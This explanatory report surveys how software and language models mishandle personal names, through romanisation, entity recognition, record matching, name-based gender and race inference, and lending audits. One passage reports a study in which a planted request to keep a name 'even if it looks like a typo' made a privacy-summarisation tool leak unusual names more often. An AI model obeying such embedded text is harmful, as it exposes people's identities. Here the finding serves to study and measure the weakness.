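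4. A language model splits the name into tokens. The letters generally survive, but the splits can hide the units that carry meaning. Du and Zhang (2024), in *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research*, give the example of the Chinese name Jianguo, whose syllables are "jian" and "guo". A widely used tokeniser splits it into "ji", "ang" and "uo".
5. A privacy tool searches the doctor's notes for names to black out. If it takes a surname for a place or a company, the name stays in the text, and later programs no longer treat it as belonging to a person.
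6. The hospital compares its records with another clinic's. The matching program reduces all the differences between two entries to a score, so it may not distinguish a typing error from a surname that the other clinic left out.
7. A translation program prepares a letter to her family doctor. It may respell the name or translate a part that looks like an ordinary word, and a reader who has only the letter can't tell what the original was.

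A mistake in recording a name can be harmless until a later step. Missing accents matter little on an appointment card, but they can prevent a program from matching María José's records from two clinics if only one clinic dropped the accents and the program treats accented and unaccented letters as different.

### Why no program can reverse "Zhang Wei"

The Chinese names 张伟 and 张薇 have the same surname but different given names. The character 伟 means "great" and is more common among men, while 薇 is the name of a plant and usually appears in women's names. In pinyin, the standard romanisation of Mandarin, the names are Zhāng Wěi and Zhāng Wēi when written with tone marks. Passports and international databases generally omit the marks, so both names become "Zhang Wei". Even tone marks would not distinguish 张伟 from 张炜, which is also Zhāng Wěi.

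The loss can be written as a short argument. Call the romanisation step *r* and any later program *g*:

r(张伟) = r(张薇) = "Zhang Wei"

so g(r(张伟)) = g(r(张薇)).

The later program receives the same input for both people, so it has to give both the same answer, or the same odds of each answer if it answers at random. A larger model or more training data changes *g*, but the information was already lost in *r*. The best that *g* can do is guess the more common original. If 80 of every 100 people called Zhang Wei were 张伟 and the other 20 were 张薇, always guessing 张伟 would be right 80% of the time but wrong for every 张薇.

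Many names that differ in characters become identical in pinyin. Du and Zhang used 58 million records from Guangdong province, in which 560,706 different given names in characters became 65,971 in pinyin. The best program they cite for guessing gender from characters was right about 81% of the time on a test set of 9,800 names, while their own program, working from pinyin, reached 72% on the same set. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) calculated the highest possible accuracy for a set of 10,000 pinyin names, chosen to include many ambiguous ones. A program that knew the exact gender split for every name and always guessed the majority would classify 79.7% of individuals correctly, and newer language models cannot beat that figure from the name alone.

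Many people can share a Chinese name even when it is written in characters, and romanising it makes it more ambiguous. In 2019 China had 294,282 registered people called 张伟, according to The China Project's *The most common Chinese names* (2020). CGTN's *Wang remains the most common surname in China* (2020) gives the split as 252,224 men and 42,058 women.

When different Chinese names become identical in pinyin, telling the people apart takes information from outside the name. She, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, tried to work out which of 65,241 Chinese physics papers had the same author. The papers contained 81,177 different names in characters and 68,601 in pinyin. Their program treated two authors with the same name as one person if they shared a co-author or an institution, wrote on very similar subjects, or cited one another. On 80 pairs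 that human annotators had checked, it scored 0.89 with characters and 0.88 with pinyin, where 1 is perfect.

This result is less reassuring than it looks because both names in every test pair had the same characters. The test contained no pairs like 张伟 and 张薇, which become identical only in pinyin. Across the whole collection, the program found 106,411 authors when names were in characters and 99,222 when they were in pinyin. Most of the missing 7,189 probably disappeared because the pinyin version merged different people.

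Human readers can also struggle to infer gender from romanised names. In *The Legibility Gap*, Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026) asked 1,500 people in China, South Korea, Italy and Germany to choose scholars for a Facebook campaign. Some participants then learned what share of their choices were women, and everybody picked one more scholar. Among the Chinese and Korean participants, this feedback raised the share who picked a Western woman from 7.8% to 17.7%. The share who picked a Chinese or Korean woman rose only from 8.1% to 9.0%. The researchers conclude that participants could not tell from the romanised names which East Asian scholars were women. That fits the results, but the two sets of names differed in culture as well as in how clearly they showed gender. Showing participants the same East Asian names in their original script would be a more direct test.

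Romanising names from other scripts causes further problems. The Japanese surnames 庄司, 庄子, 東海林 and 小路 can all become "Shōji", but 東海林 can also be read as "Tōkairin". *Agentic Username Suggestion and Multimodal Gender Detection in Online Platforms* (2025) points out that Persian has no standard romanisation, so one name can have several plausible Latin spellings. Matching programs are therefore prone to treat two Chinese people as the same person, and one Iranian as two different people.

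### Finding names in text

Early studies compared error rates between social groups. In 2020, researchers at Twitter tested name-recognition tools by placing 123 names from eight groups, including Black women and Muslim men, in millions of computer-generated sentences. According to VentureBeat, one tool recognized 96% of white men's names and 70% of Black women's. All the models but one were most accurate on white names, and the exception was most accurate on Muslim men's names. Each group had so few names that a handful of difficult ones could account for much of a gap, and the tools are now out of date.

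Newer work suggests that a name's spelling strongly affects whether language models recognise it. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, an organisation, a disease, a mineral or a bacterium, such as the Brazilian name Albanir and the surname Adomite, which resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into short passages that could be about a person or a thing and asked 12 language models to find personal information. GPT-5 found 72% of these names and GPT-5-mini found 86%. GPT-5 found 97% of 200 common American first names, but only 12% of the names that looked like minerals. Later generations of models generally did better.

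The passages were deliberately difficult. People who took a similar test recognised about two-thirds of the names that the models often got wrong, and they mistook 40% of the things for people. Pham and colleagues grouped the names by spelling, not by their bearers' ethnicity, so the results show that people with certain names get worse service but only suggest that some ethnic groups do. After Gemini 2.5 Flash saw one worked example of an odd-looking name, the share of names it found rose from 78% to 95%.

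Pham and colleagues also simulated conversations passing through Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use its Claude models without reading what they wrote. Clio's summaries should leave out names. When the user's text included a request to keep the name intact "even if it looks like a typo", the summaries leaked unusual names 18% of the time, up from 4% without it. The rate for common names stayed at about 7.6%, mostly because names such as Austin and Virginia are also places. So people with unusual names were less protected than others only when the request was present.

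Naming customs can also make names easier for software to find. *Named Entity Recognition for the Kurdish Sorani Language* (2025) reports that programs for Kurdish recognised people better than places or organisations, probably because honorifics and patronymics give reliable cues. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), researchers trained programs to remove American identifiers from medical notes, then tested them on names from other languages, including Mandarin, Hindi and Bengali. The programs usually found masculine and feminine names at rates less than five percentage points apart. Training on all the language variants improved results on all of them, which suggests that some gaps in name recognition come from training on too narrow a range of names and are fairly easy to reduce.

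### Tokens and first-name bias

Tokenisation attracted attention as a possible technical explanation for bias. If models split Black women's names into more tokens than white men's, they might treat the names differently for that reason alone. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) confirmed the difference in splitting for 5,748 American first names. White names and men's names were the most likely to be a single token in BERT, a language model from 2018. But the split depends on the model. For example, "Nancy" is one token in BERT and two in GPT-2.

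An and Rudinger then gave BERT multiple-choice questions about social situations, in which the right answer should not depend on anyone's name. They inserted 686 names and recorded which words in the wrong answers tended to mislead the model for each name. For most pairs of groups, these patterns of mistakes identified a name's group with close to 100% accuracy, compared with the about 50% expected if the model had treated both groups alike. The patterns still differed by race among names with the same number of tokens, and by number of tokens among names of the same race and gender.

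Tokenisation therefore explained part of the differences, but the demographic explanation was still needed. Training BERT further on questions with a balanced mix of names did not remove the differences, so they probably came from its original training. The experiment shows that the model treated the groups differently, but not which group fared worse, and the differences can be small even when the patterns of mistakes are perfectly separable. The results for two other models of the period were similar but weaker. More recent work with Florida voters' names, described earlier, likewise found that a model's vocabulary affects how it treats names of the same race and gender.

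### Matching records

TransUnion's software matched people who were different. Matching programs can also make the opposite mistake and fail to connect two records of one person, which could hide a patient's allergy or leave a child out of a study. The usual method gives each agreement between two records a weight:

weight = log₂(m / u)

Here *m* is the probability that two records of the same person agree on the name, and *u* is the probability that records of two different people agree by chance. Suppose *m* is 0.95. Agreement on a surname adds about 9.9 points if one pair in 1,000 would share it by chance, and about 6.6 if one pair in 100 would. Many programs use a single average for all surnames, which gives too much credit for a match on a common name and too little for a match on a rare one.

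Groups can differ in *m* as well. If clerks misspell some groups' names more often, true pairs from those groups will disagree more often, and a program that assumes one error rate for everyone will miss more of them. Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mitigating Ethnoracial-Based Linkage Bias with Feature and Frequency-Aware Methods*, using 8.7 million voter records from North Carolina. They added artificial errors and set each program to miss 20% of true matches overall. White voters consistently had the lowest share of missed matches, while Black, Asian and Hispanic voters had higher shares when the errors followed patterns specific to each group.

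Adjusting for how rare a surname is reduced the gaps but did not close them. A method that also used characteristics of the first name gave the most even results, but it modestly increased false matches. The errors were simulated, and one scenario assumed that minority voters' records contained more of them, so the size of the gaps depends partly on that assumption. The study is still good evidence that the same matching rule can produce unequal results when error rates differ between groups.

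### Translation

Evidence about translation is more indirect. *Do Not Change Me* (2025) tested whether translation systems copy text that should stay unchanged, such as social media handles and emojis, and found that they often altered it. Google Translate was the most likely to get a single character wrong, and handles were the hardest category for three systems when the changes were large. Changing one letter of a surname can turn it into someone else's, so these results are a reason to check how the same systems treat names. They do not show whether people from some countries have their names altered more often than people from others.

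### When poor service becomes misrepresentation

Most of these measured failures are quality-of-service harms. A privacy tool that overlooks the name Albanir gives one person worse protection, and a matching program that misses more Hispanic voters serves that group less well. Neither failure conveys anything about how Brazilians or Hispanic Americans name their children.

A system misrepresents a custom when it shows or stores a name according to a rule that the people who bear it don't follow. If a hospital writes to Isa bin Osman as "Mr Osman", it treats his father's given name as his family's surname. If it stores the father's name of every Malay patient under "family name", anyone who analyses the database will find families whose surname seems to change with each generation. The program may work as designed and never produce an error message.

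Some failures both give people worse service and misrepresent them. A person with a single name cannot finish a form that requires a surname, and the message "surname missing" wrongly implies that their name is incomplete. According to the W3C guidance, people in this position type "." or "Mr." to get past the form, and the database then stores that text as their surname.

Romanisation is harder to classify. Writing 张薇 as "Zhang Wei" misrepresents nothing by itself, and a woman with that name may well sign her own papers that way. It misrepresents the naming custom when somebody treats a feature of the spelling as a feature of the name, for example by listing "Wei" as a gender-neutral Chinese name. "Wei" is the spelling of several given names, some of them unisex and others clearly masculine or feminine to a reader of Chinese.

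This distinction matters for the claim that flattened customs do representational harm. High error rates do not prove that software flattens naming customs, and they are not needed to show it, since looking at the form may be enough. None of the experiments on recognition or matching tested whether people who use these systems come to believe that everyone has a first name and a surname.

### The case for standard fields and the W3C's reply

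Programmers have practical reasons for splitting names into parts. An airline may need a surname to compare with a passport, a library sorts authors by surname, and a bank wants to greet customers politely in letters. Programs that exchange records also need a shared definition of each field. If only the full name is stored, software has to split it, and Cowan (2011), commenting on a draft of the W3C guidance, warned that automatic splitting is "very error-prone". A program cannot determine from a three-word name whether the middle word belongs with the given name or the surname. On this view, it is better to ask people for the parts than to guess.

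Separate name fields can also help software handle different naming customs. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard codes for the world's characters, has published rules for arranging the parts of a name to suit the language and the occasion. The Unicode Consortium (2023) explains that an email greeting and a diploma need different forms of the same name. Software can produce both only if each part of the name is labelled. Before proposing the rules, the Consortium reviewed single names in Indonesia, patronymics in Iceland and Arabic names that list ancestors. However, it based the fields on those in existing standards and commercial products, so a name that fits those standards badly may still have to be forced into the fields.

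The W3C advises designers to consider first whether they need separate name parts at all. If they don't, a single field for the full name, as the person writes it, is simpler and avoids most of the problems. If they need a part for a particular purpose, they can ask for it by that purpose. "What should we call you?" works for Mr Dũng, Björk and a Thai user who goes by a nickname, and nobody has to know which part of their name counts as the surname.

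Where separate fields are unavoidable, the guidance recommends "given name" and "family name" over "first name" and "last name", which confuse people who write the family name first. It concedes that even these labels don't fit Icelanders. It also advises designers to:

- leave the family name optional, and accept names of one letter;
- allow spaces, hyphens and apostrophes, and keep capitals as the person typed them, so that "van der Waals" survives;
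- allow enough storage, since a Japanese name of four characters may take up 12 bytes;
- offer Japanese users a field for pronunciation, because programs sort Japanese names by sound and the characters don't always determine it.

Making a separate form for each country does not solve the problem, because the answers often go into one central database, which then has to represent every custom the forms allowed for.

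A system can combine the two positions by storing the full name as its bearer wrote it and adding parts only where a task requires them. The full name is then available for checking when a part turns out to be wrong. This approach requires longer forms, protection for more personal data and changes to old software, so a small organisation might reasonably decide that it needs only the full name.

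For Zhang Wei, the most useful addition is a field for the name in its original script. Under the W3C guidance, designers should decide whether they want a name in the person's own script, in Latin letters or in both. A journal that stored both could print "Zhang Wei" on an article and still distinguish 张伟 from 张薇 in its index. It would have to ask authors for the characters, because it could not reconstruct them from the Latin spelling. It would also need a further marker, such as a personal identifier, to distinguish the many authors who share the name 张伟.

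## How inferring gender and race from names erases people, and why it is still done

Large databases of academic papers seldom record their authors' gender or race, so anyone who wants to know how many are women, or Black, has to ask the authors or guess. Guessing from names is quick, cheap and common in both research and business. In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) found 945 citations for four popular gender tools alone. These tools misclassify some groups far more often than others and have no category for some people. Their defenders reply that much discrimination would go unnoticed without them.

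### From a name to a label

Most of the tools apply Bayes' rule, which combines how common a name is within a group with how large the group is:

P(woman | Leslie) = P(Leslie | woman) × P(woman) / P(Leslie)

The left-hand side, the probability that someone called Leslie is a woman, is the share of Leslies in a reference population who are women, so a program can look it up. Lockhart and colleagues use 77% as an illustration. A program that has to return one label picks the likelier one and labels every Leslie a woman. It is wrong for 23% of Leslies overall, but for 0% of the women and 100% of everyone else. As with Zhang Wei, no program that uses only the name can get the overall error rate any lower, and statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error rate.

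The figure of 77% also holds only for populations like the reference population. If half the people in that population are women, the name is 77/23, or about 3.35, times as common among women as among everyone else. In another population, the odds that a Leslie is a woman are 3.35 times the odds for any member of that population. Women make up 33% of the American Sociological Association's section on mathematical sociology and 83% of its section on sex and gender.

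| Women in the population | Odds for any member | Odds for a Leslie | Chance that a Leslie is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.35 | 77% |
| 33% | 0.49 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 83% | 4.88 | 16.3 | 94% |

A program that applied 77% everywhere would overestimate the number of women among mathematical sociologists named Leslie and underestimate it in the other section. When a name is more evenly split between women and men, the most likely label can also change. Gautam and colleagues give the example of Miaoran, which a tool might report as 60% female. If that figure came from a population with equal numbers of women and men, it would fall to about 42% among the mathematical sociologists, and the best single label for every Miaoran there would change from woman to man.

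Reference populations differ in practice too. *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification* (Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore, 2023) pooled 36 public sources covering more than 150 countries. In that data, giving every Leslie the more common gender label would mislabel 42% of them.

### Three routes to erasure

A tool erases some people because it has no label for them. US birth statistics record no babies as non-binary, so a tool that learns from them can't return "non-binary" for anyone. Testing may not reveal this gap. Van Buskirk and colleagues took one of their three test sets from a survey that asked US academics their gender, but left out the fewer than 1% who answered "Other identity" or "Prefer not to say". Their program's match rate of around 96% therefore covers only people who fit its two labels.

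Tools that infer race from names have the same problem. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022) estimated the race of 1.6 million first authors at US institutions. It removed the categories for American Indians and Alaska Natives and for people of two or more races, because the method is unreliable for such small groups, and spread the remainder over four larger categories. The removed categories made up 2.45% of the total, or about 39,000 authors.

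Giving everyone the majority label erases people even when a label for them exists. Van Buskirk and colleagues guessed "male" for every name that appeared in none of their sources. The guess matched the recorded gender up to 77.5% of the time because most of these people were men, but it mislabeled every woman. The paid service NamSor, which offers a guess for any name, matched 72% to 77% and did not clearly beat the blanket guess. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have little reason to prefer NamSor.

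The 2010 US census recorded 693,023 people with the surname Lee, of whom 43.8% were Asian, 37.3% white, 16.9% Black and 2% Hispanic. A program that gives each surname its most common label labels them all Asian, which leaves about 117,000 Black people out of its count of Black people.

The cautious alternative, dropping unclear names, removes people from the data. In one of Van Buskirk and colleagues' test sets, 85% of the men but only 78% of the women had common, strongly gendered names. Men made up 72.7% of the set. The program estimated this share at 73.2% when it classified everyone it could and at 74.5% when it used only the clear names, so the stricter rule made the estimate slightly less accurate.

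Dropping unclear names does more damage when inferring race. Kozlowski and colleagues tested a rule that labels a person only if at least 90% of the people with their name belong to one group. It keeps Rodriguez (94% Hispanic) and Washington (92% Black) and drops Lee. Every version they tried severely undercounted Black authors, and most versions overcounted white ones. Slavery left Black and white Americans with many of the same surnames, so relatively few Black people have a name that meets the threshold.

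The size of the undercount depends on the baseline. Kozlowski and colleagues had no self-reports from the authors they studied, so they compared each rule with a count that splits every author across the groups in census proportions. But the census describes the whole population, and Black people are underrepresented in science, so the Leslie problem applies here too and the baseline probably contains too many Black authors. The direction of the bias is still convincing because it follows from how the names are distributed.

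Majority labels and dropped names remove only those members of a group who have atypical names, and the people who remain can make the group look more uniform than it is. Gautam and colleagues make a similar point about transgender people, whom a system that infers gender from names can count only if they conform to the assumptions built into it.

### What 19,924 scholars said about themselves

Lockhart and colleagues asked people about their own identities, whereas many earlier tests compared a program's guesses with those of human annotators. They emailed 139,882 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 (14%) took the survey. It covered gender, transgender identity, race or ethnicity, sexuality, disability, changes of name and parents' education. The researchers then ran the authors' published names through four gender tools and four race tools.

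They scored the tools generously. If a gender tool returned "unknown", they left that person out. If a race tool offered several labels and one of them matched, they counted the answer as correct.

Overall, the most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of the people it classified, and the best of the four tools was wrong for 4.4%. But error rates differed greatly between groups.

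| Group | Misgendered by genderize.io |
|---|---|
| Everyone classified | 4.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

The tool misgendered between 6% and 7% of women and about 2% of men, making the rate for women 3.5 times as high. The rate for Chinese women is so high partly because romanised spellings lose much of the information about gender in the original characters. Non-binary people were under 1% of the sample but accounted for roughly one error in six. They also explain most of the figure for transgender people, since they were 92% of the transgender scholars the tool misgendered. The tool misgendered only 8% of transgender men.

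Error rates also varied with traits that the tool was not inferring. Scholars with disabilities had a higher error rate than others, and 60% of those misgendered were non-binary. Anyone who used inferred gender to study disability among academics would therefore have skewed data. The differences between groups persisted when Lockhart and colleagues accepted only guesses that a tool rated at least 99% likely.

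The race tools were wrong for between 14% and 53% of people. Gautam and colleagues cite 86% from this study as an error rate, but it is the highest accuracy. Even the best tool was wrong for between 55% and 80% of people who described themselves as Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, or "Other", but it was wrong for less than 10% of white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese people. So a Chinese woman's romanised name can be a good guide to her ethnicity but a poor one to her gender.

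These results come from people who publish in English-language social science journals and chose to answer a survey, so the overall rate of 4.6% is little guide to, for example, the customers of an Indian bank. Lockhart and colleagues expect the rates for particular subgroups to apply better to other populations. Gautam and colleagues are less willing to generalise, and advise readers not to trust a name-based result unless somebody has checked it against what people in that setting say about themselves.

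### Why better data would not remove the errors

Van Buskirk and colleagues found that their program and four paid services were all about as accurate as is possible from names alone. Their program matched the recorded gender for about 99% of people with common, strongly gendered names and about 70% of those with weakly gendered ones. Accuracy did not consistently improve when they used a predicted country of origin to refine the guess for names such as Jean, which the French tend to give to boys and Americans to girls. More data would help with rare names but wouldn't make Kim or Leslie less ambiguous.

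Developers may also reasonably want to misgender women and men at the same rate and to get the total number of women right, but they can't do both unless the groups are the same size or the program makes no errors. If a program mislabels 5% of 700 men and 5% of 300 women, it labels 35 men as women and 15 women as men, so it counts 320 women. To reach 300, the errors in each direction have to be equal. With 21 errors each way, the total is correct, but the program misgenders 3% of the men and 7% of the women.

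Surveying part of a population can correct an estimated total without changing any individual label. Suppose a program labels 30% of a journal's authors as women, and a survey of some of them finds that it labels 93% of women correctly and 2% of men as women. If *p* is the true share of women, then 0.30 = 0.93*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*), which gives about 31%. But the equation has no term for non-binary authors. It also fails if error rates vary within the population, as they did in Lockhart and colleagues' survey. Parents' education affected errors about race in opposite directions for Black and Indian scholars, so the same correction would not work for both groups.

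### The case for inferring race in lending

The best argument for name-based inference is that it can uncover allocative harm. Van Buskirk and colleagues credit it with making hundreds of studies possible, including work on bias in juries and the pandemic's effect on women scientists. In US lending, the law makes race hard to observe. Lenders record it for mortgages but generally may not ask about it for other loans, so a bank that turns down Black applicants for car loans too often may have no record that shows it.

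Lenders and health insurers fill this gap with BISG, the method that combines a surname with an address. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, describe its purpose as checking that decisions do not discriminate by race. The calculation is another use of Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

For each group, the program multiplies the group's share of people with the surname by its share of the local population, then divides by its share of the national population. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose an applicant called Lee lives in a neighbourhood that is 60% Black, 30% white, 5% Asian and 5% Hispanic. Black people make up 16.9% of people called Lee and were 12.4% of the national population in the 2010 census, so their result is 16.9 × 60/12.4, or about 82. The results for the four groups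 add up to about 143, so the program estimates a 57% chance that the applicant is Black.

| Information about an applicant called Lee | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname only | 44% | 17% | 2% | 37% |
| Lives where 60% are Black and 30% white | 31% | 57% | under 1% | 12% |
| Lives where 90% are white and 4% Black | 32% | 7% | under 1% | 61% |

The method assumes that, within each racial group, people called Lee are spread across neighbourhoods in the same way as everyone else. In an audit, it will usually label a Black applicant called Lee who lives in a mostly white area as "white", even though being in a small minority may be what exposes them to discrimination.

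### Probabilities in place of labels

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, measured such errors in a commercial file of American voters, whose race the vendor had predicted from information such as name and address. North Carolina asks voters to state their race, so the researchers could compare the file with 6.4 million people's own answers. The vendor labelled 84.4% of voters correctly, but it labelled 28.2% fewer people as Black than had described themselves that way, a shortfall of more than 400,000, and 10.1% more as white. Labelling only the voters whose most likely race had a probability of at least 80% raised accuracy to 92.8%, but it left out about a third of voters and made the Black undercount worse.

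Much of the shortfall comes from turning probabilities into labels. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 40% chance of being Black and a 60% chance of being white. If you labelled each applicant with the more likely race, you would count no Black applicants, whereas adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of 40. Dong et al. and Kozlowski et al. both recommend working with the probabilities where possible. In an analysis of voter turnout by race and income, Dong et al. found that using probabilities reproduced the results from self-reported race, while using labels distorted them.

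However, 16.3 of the 28.2 percentage points by which the file fell short came from errors in the probabilities themselves, and even perfect probabilities can hide discrimination. Suppose that, among those 100 applicants, the lender rejects 12 of the 40 Black people (30%) and 6 of the 60 white people (10%). An auditor who sees only names and addresses would attribute 40% of the 18 rejections (7.2) to Black applicants and the other 10.8 to white applicants, so both groups would appear to have a rejection rate of 18%. The auditor can detect a gap only by comparing applicants whose probabilities differ, so finding no gap is weak evidence that a lender treats people equally. Inaccurate models can also exaggerate disparities, as they did in two studies that Dong and colleagues cite.

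If a task needs labels, such as deciding which voters a campaign should contact, Dong and colleagues propose assigning them jointly so that the totals match the probabilities. This roughly halved the distortion in the totals and reduced accuracy only from 84.4% to 84.1%. But the method deliberately gives some people a label that is not their most likely one. Two people with identical probabilities can also receive different labels, which may be acceptable for a statistic but would be hard to justify to either of them.

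### The legal position in late 2026

American regulators now have much less use for these audits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April 2026 it published a rule declaring that the Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. The rule took effect on 21 July. It removed an "effects test" that had been in the regulations since 1977, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already dropped disparate impact from its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, which a table of approval rates by inferred race does not provide. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing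 disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The new rule concerns what lenders are liable for, so they can presumably still audit themselves. The rule may not survive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued to overturn the changes on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the organisations representing them. This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. States can also set their own rules. New Jersey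 has adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, as Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

### When inferred labels decide who gets what

Some systems use inferred race or gender to change outcomes, not just to audit them afterwards, so a wrong label can directly deprive someone of an opportunity. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with a LinkedIn algorithm that reorders candidates so that each group's share of the top places matches its share of the whole list.

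The researchers applied the algorithm to 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrians. The sources recorded each person's gender as male or female, and paid annotators judged race from photographs. The researchers first ran the algorithm with these labels, then with labels inferred from names or faces. In simulations, the rankings became less fair as the labels became less accurate.

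When the algorithm reordered the chess players using inferred labels, the list was much less fair than when it used the recorded information. With one name-based tool, the list was even less fair than the original, unadjusted one. That tool labelled some high-scoring men as women, so the algorithm treated women as already well represented near the top and moved the actual women up by less. The tool also labelled 15 white and two Asian men as Hispanic, which left actual Hispanic men with a smaller share of the top places than before.

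Among the founders, a different tool did not label three high-scoring Black men as Black, so the algorithm moved two low-scoring Black men close to the top. The results for the equestrians were better overall, but Ghosh and colleagues report that Hispanic men ended up at a disadvantage they had not had in the original list.

The study covers one algorithm, and its race labels record what annotators saw, not what people said about themselves. It still shows that misrecognition can cause the allocative harm that a fairness measure is supposed to prevent. Later researchers have designed rankings around probabilities. *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (2023) describes one such design, by Mehrotra and Vishnoi. Ghosh and colleagues had already pointed out that this approach makes rankings fair on average over many lists but doesn't guarantee that any one list is fair. They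 think that might be enough for online dating but not for hiring, where a candidate may appear on only one list.

### Two sets of rules for researchers

Lockhart and colleagues end with five principles. Researchers should be ready to refuse to infer at all, and should use names when studying how others perceive people. They should use local knowledge to fit the tool to the population, and apply it only to groups for which it is accurate. Finally, they should report totals instead of labelling individuals, after checking the error in that population. As an example of local knowledge, Lockhart and colleagues cite a study of one Indonesian regency where parents' choice between Javanese, Indonesian and Arabic names strongly indicates how religious they are. The study's model worked there but would make little sense in most other places.

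Gautam and colleagues are stricter, and they describe some earlier positions on the subject as "insufficiently radical".

| Use of names | Lockhart and colleagues | Gautam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studying how people react to a name | Appropriate | Can be acceptable |
| Testing a language model with invented people | Not discussed | Marginally acceptable |
| Estimating a group's share of a real population | Acceptable in aggregate, with the error checked | Unacceptable unless the people state their identity |
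| Labelling real individuals | Only for groups with few errors | Unacceptable |

They agree most about perception, where a name can be sound evidence, though people do not all read a name the same way. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Lakisha Jackson was the name respondents most consistently read as a Black person's, but 11% did not read it that way.

Lockhart and colleagues' advice to study only groups with few errors is risky because it can lead researchers to drop the people the tools already serve worst. A study that compares authors with East Asian and British names is more accurate because it doesn't have to distinguish Black from white Americans, but it can't reveal anything about racism against Black authors. Lockhart and colleagues accept that these tools can't answer some questions.

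The main disagreement is over using names to count people by gender and race. Gautam and colleagues argue that this misrepresents people who are already marginalised, and they refuse to accept that harm as "collateral damage", especially when the purpose is fairness. They recommend asking people instead. That is good advice for a study of a few thousand researchers with public email addresses, although a response rate as low as Lockhart and colleagues' 14% causes its own problems. The advice is much harder to follow in lending, where the law generally stops lenders from asking. Refusing to infer gender and race from names there would leave some discrimination undetected in order to avoid misrecognising people in a calculation that most of them will never see.

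That seems too great a loss when auditors use probabilities, publish only totals, check them against self-reported data where any exists, and keep the results out of decisions about individual customers. The last condition matters because a probability can work as a label. Kozlowski and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it doesn't identify any individual's race, but a file that gives someone called Rodriguez a 94% chance of being Hispanic comes close to doing so. Gautam and colleagues warn that classifying people by name can endanger members of persecuted groups, and a file compiled for an audit could be misused in that way.

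The case for the stricter rule is stronger outside audits, because a company that guesses customers' genders to address them correctly could ask them instead, and so could a conference that prints badges. Asking also requires care. As Ghosh and colleagues note, the options on a form limit which groups a fairness measure can help, and people may have good reasons not to answer.

The audit argument also doesn't cover people the tools have no label for. An audit by inferred gender has no category for non-binary applicants, so it would not detect it if a lender rejected every one of them.

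## What language models assume from a name

Tools that infer gender or race return a label, which an auditor can compare with what people say about themselves. A chatbot can act on a similar guess without stating it, and the user rarely learns what it would have told someone with a different name.

A chatbot may get a name from what a user types, such as a request for help with an email, or from a document, such as a CV that a recruiter uploads. It may also keep the name in memory and use it in later conversations. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis in which the user's name was the most common single item in stored memories. Someone who gave their name to sign a letter may therefore get cooking suggestions influenced by it weeks later.

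### From a name to a culture

Pawar and colleagues tested this influence with 900 first names, the 30 most popular in each of 30 countries according to a dataset of Facebook users. Half were men's names and half women's. They told each model "My name is [name]" and then asked a general question about food and drink, clothing, or traditions and rituals. The main results cover four models that anyone can download: Aya, DeepSeek, Llama 3 and Mistral-Nemo. A further test used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

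Another language model classified whether each answer leaned towards the culture that the study assigned to the name, based mainly on the first suggestion in the answer. An answer that drew on several cultures did not count as leaning towards any. The classifications matched human judgements on 91% of a sample of 300 answers.

Even without a name, the models' suggestions came disproportionately from a few countries, including the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy. The researchers therefore subtracted this default:

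effect of a name = share of answers leaning towards a culture, given a name from it − share leaning towards that culture with no name

For example, if 12% of answers leaned toward Italian culture when the user had an Italian name, and 4% did when no name was given, the effect would be 0.08.

Across countries, names raised the typical share of answers that leaned towards the name's culture from 0.1% to 5% for clothing questions, the largest increase, and from 6.1% to 9.8% for questions about traditions. The effect was much stronger for Korean and Japanese names and, in several models, for Russian ones. The share reached 20% to 35% for Japan, Korea, India and the United States.

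For Swiss, Canadian and Swedish names, some models had negative values, meaning they made fewer suggestions from those countries than without a name. These values are probably small, because a share can't fall below zero and the default share averaged under 2% in every model. The paper's conclusion instead lists Ireland, Brazil and the Philippines as countries whose names led to more varied and generic answers.

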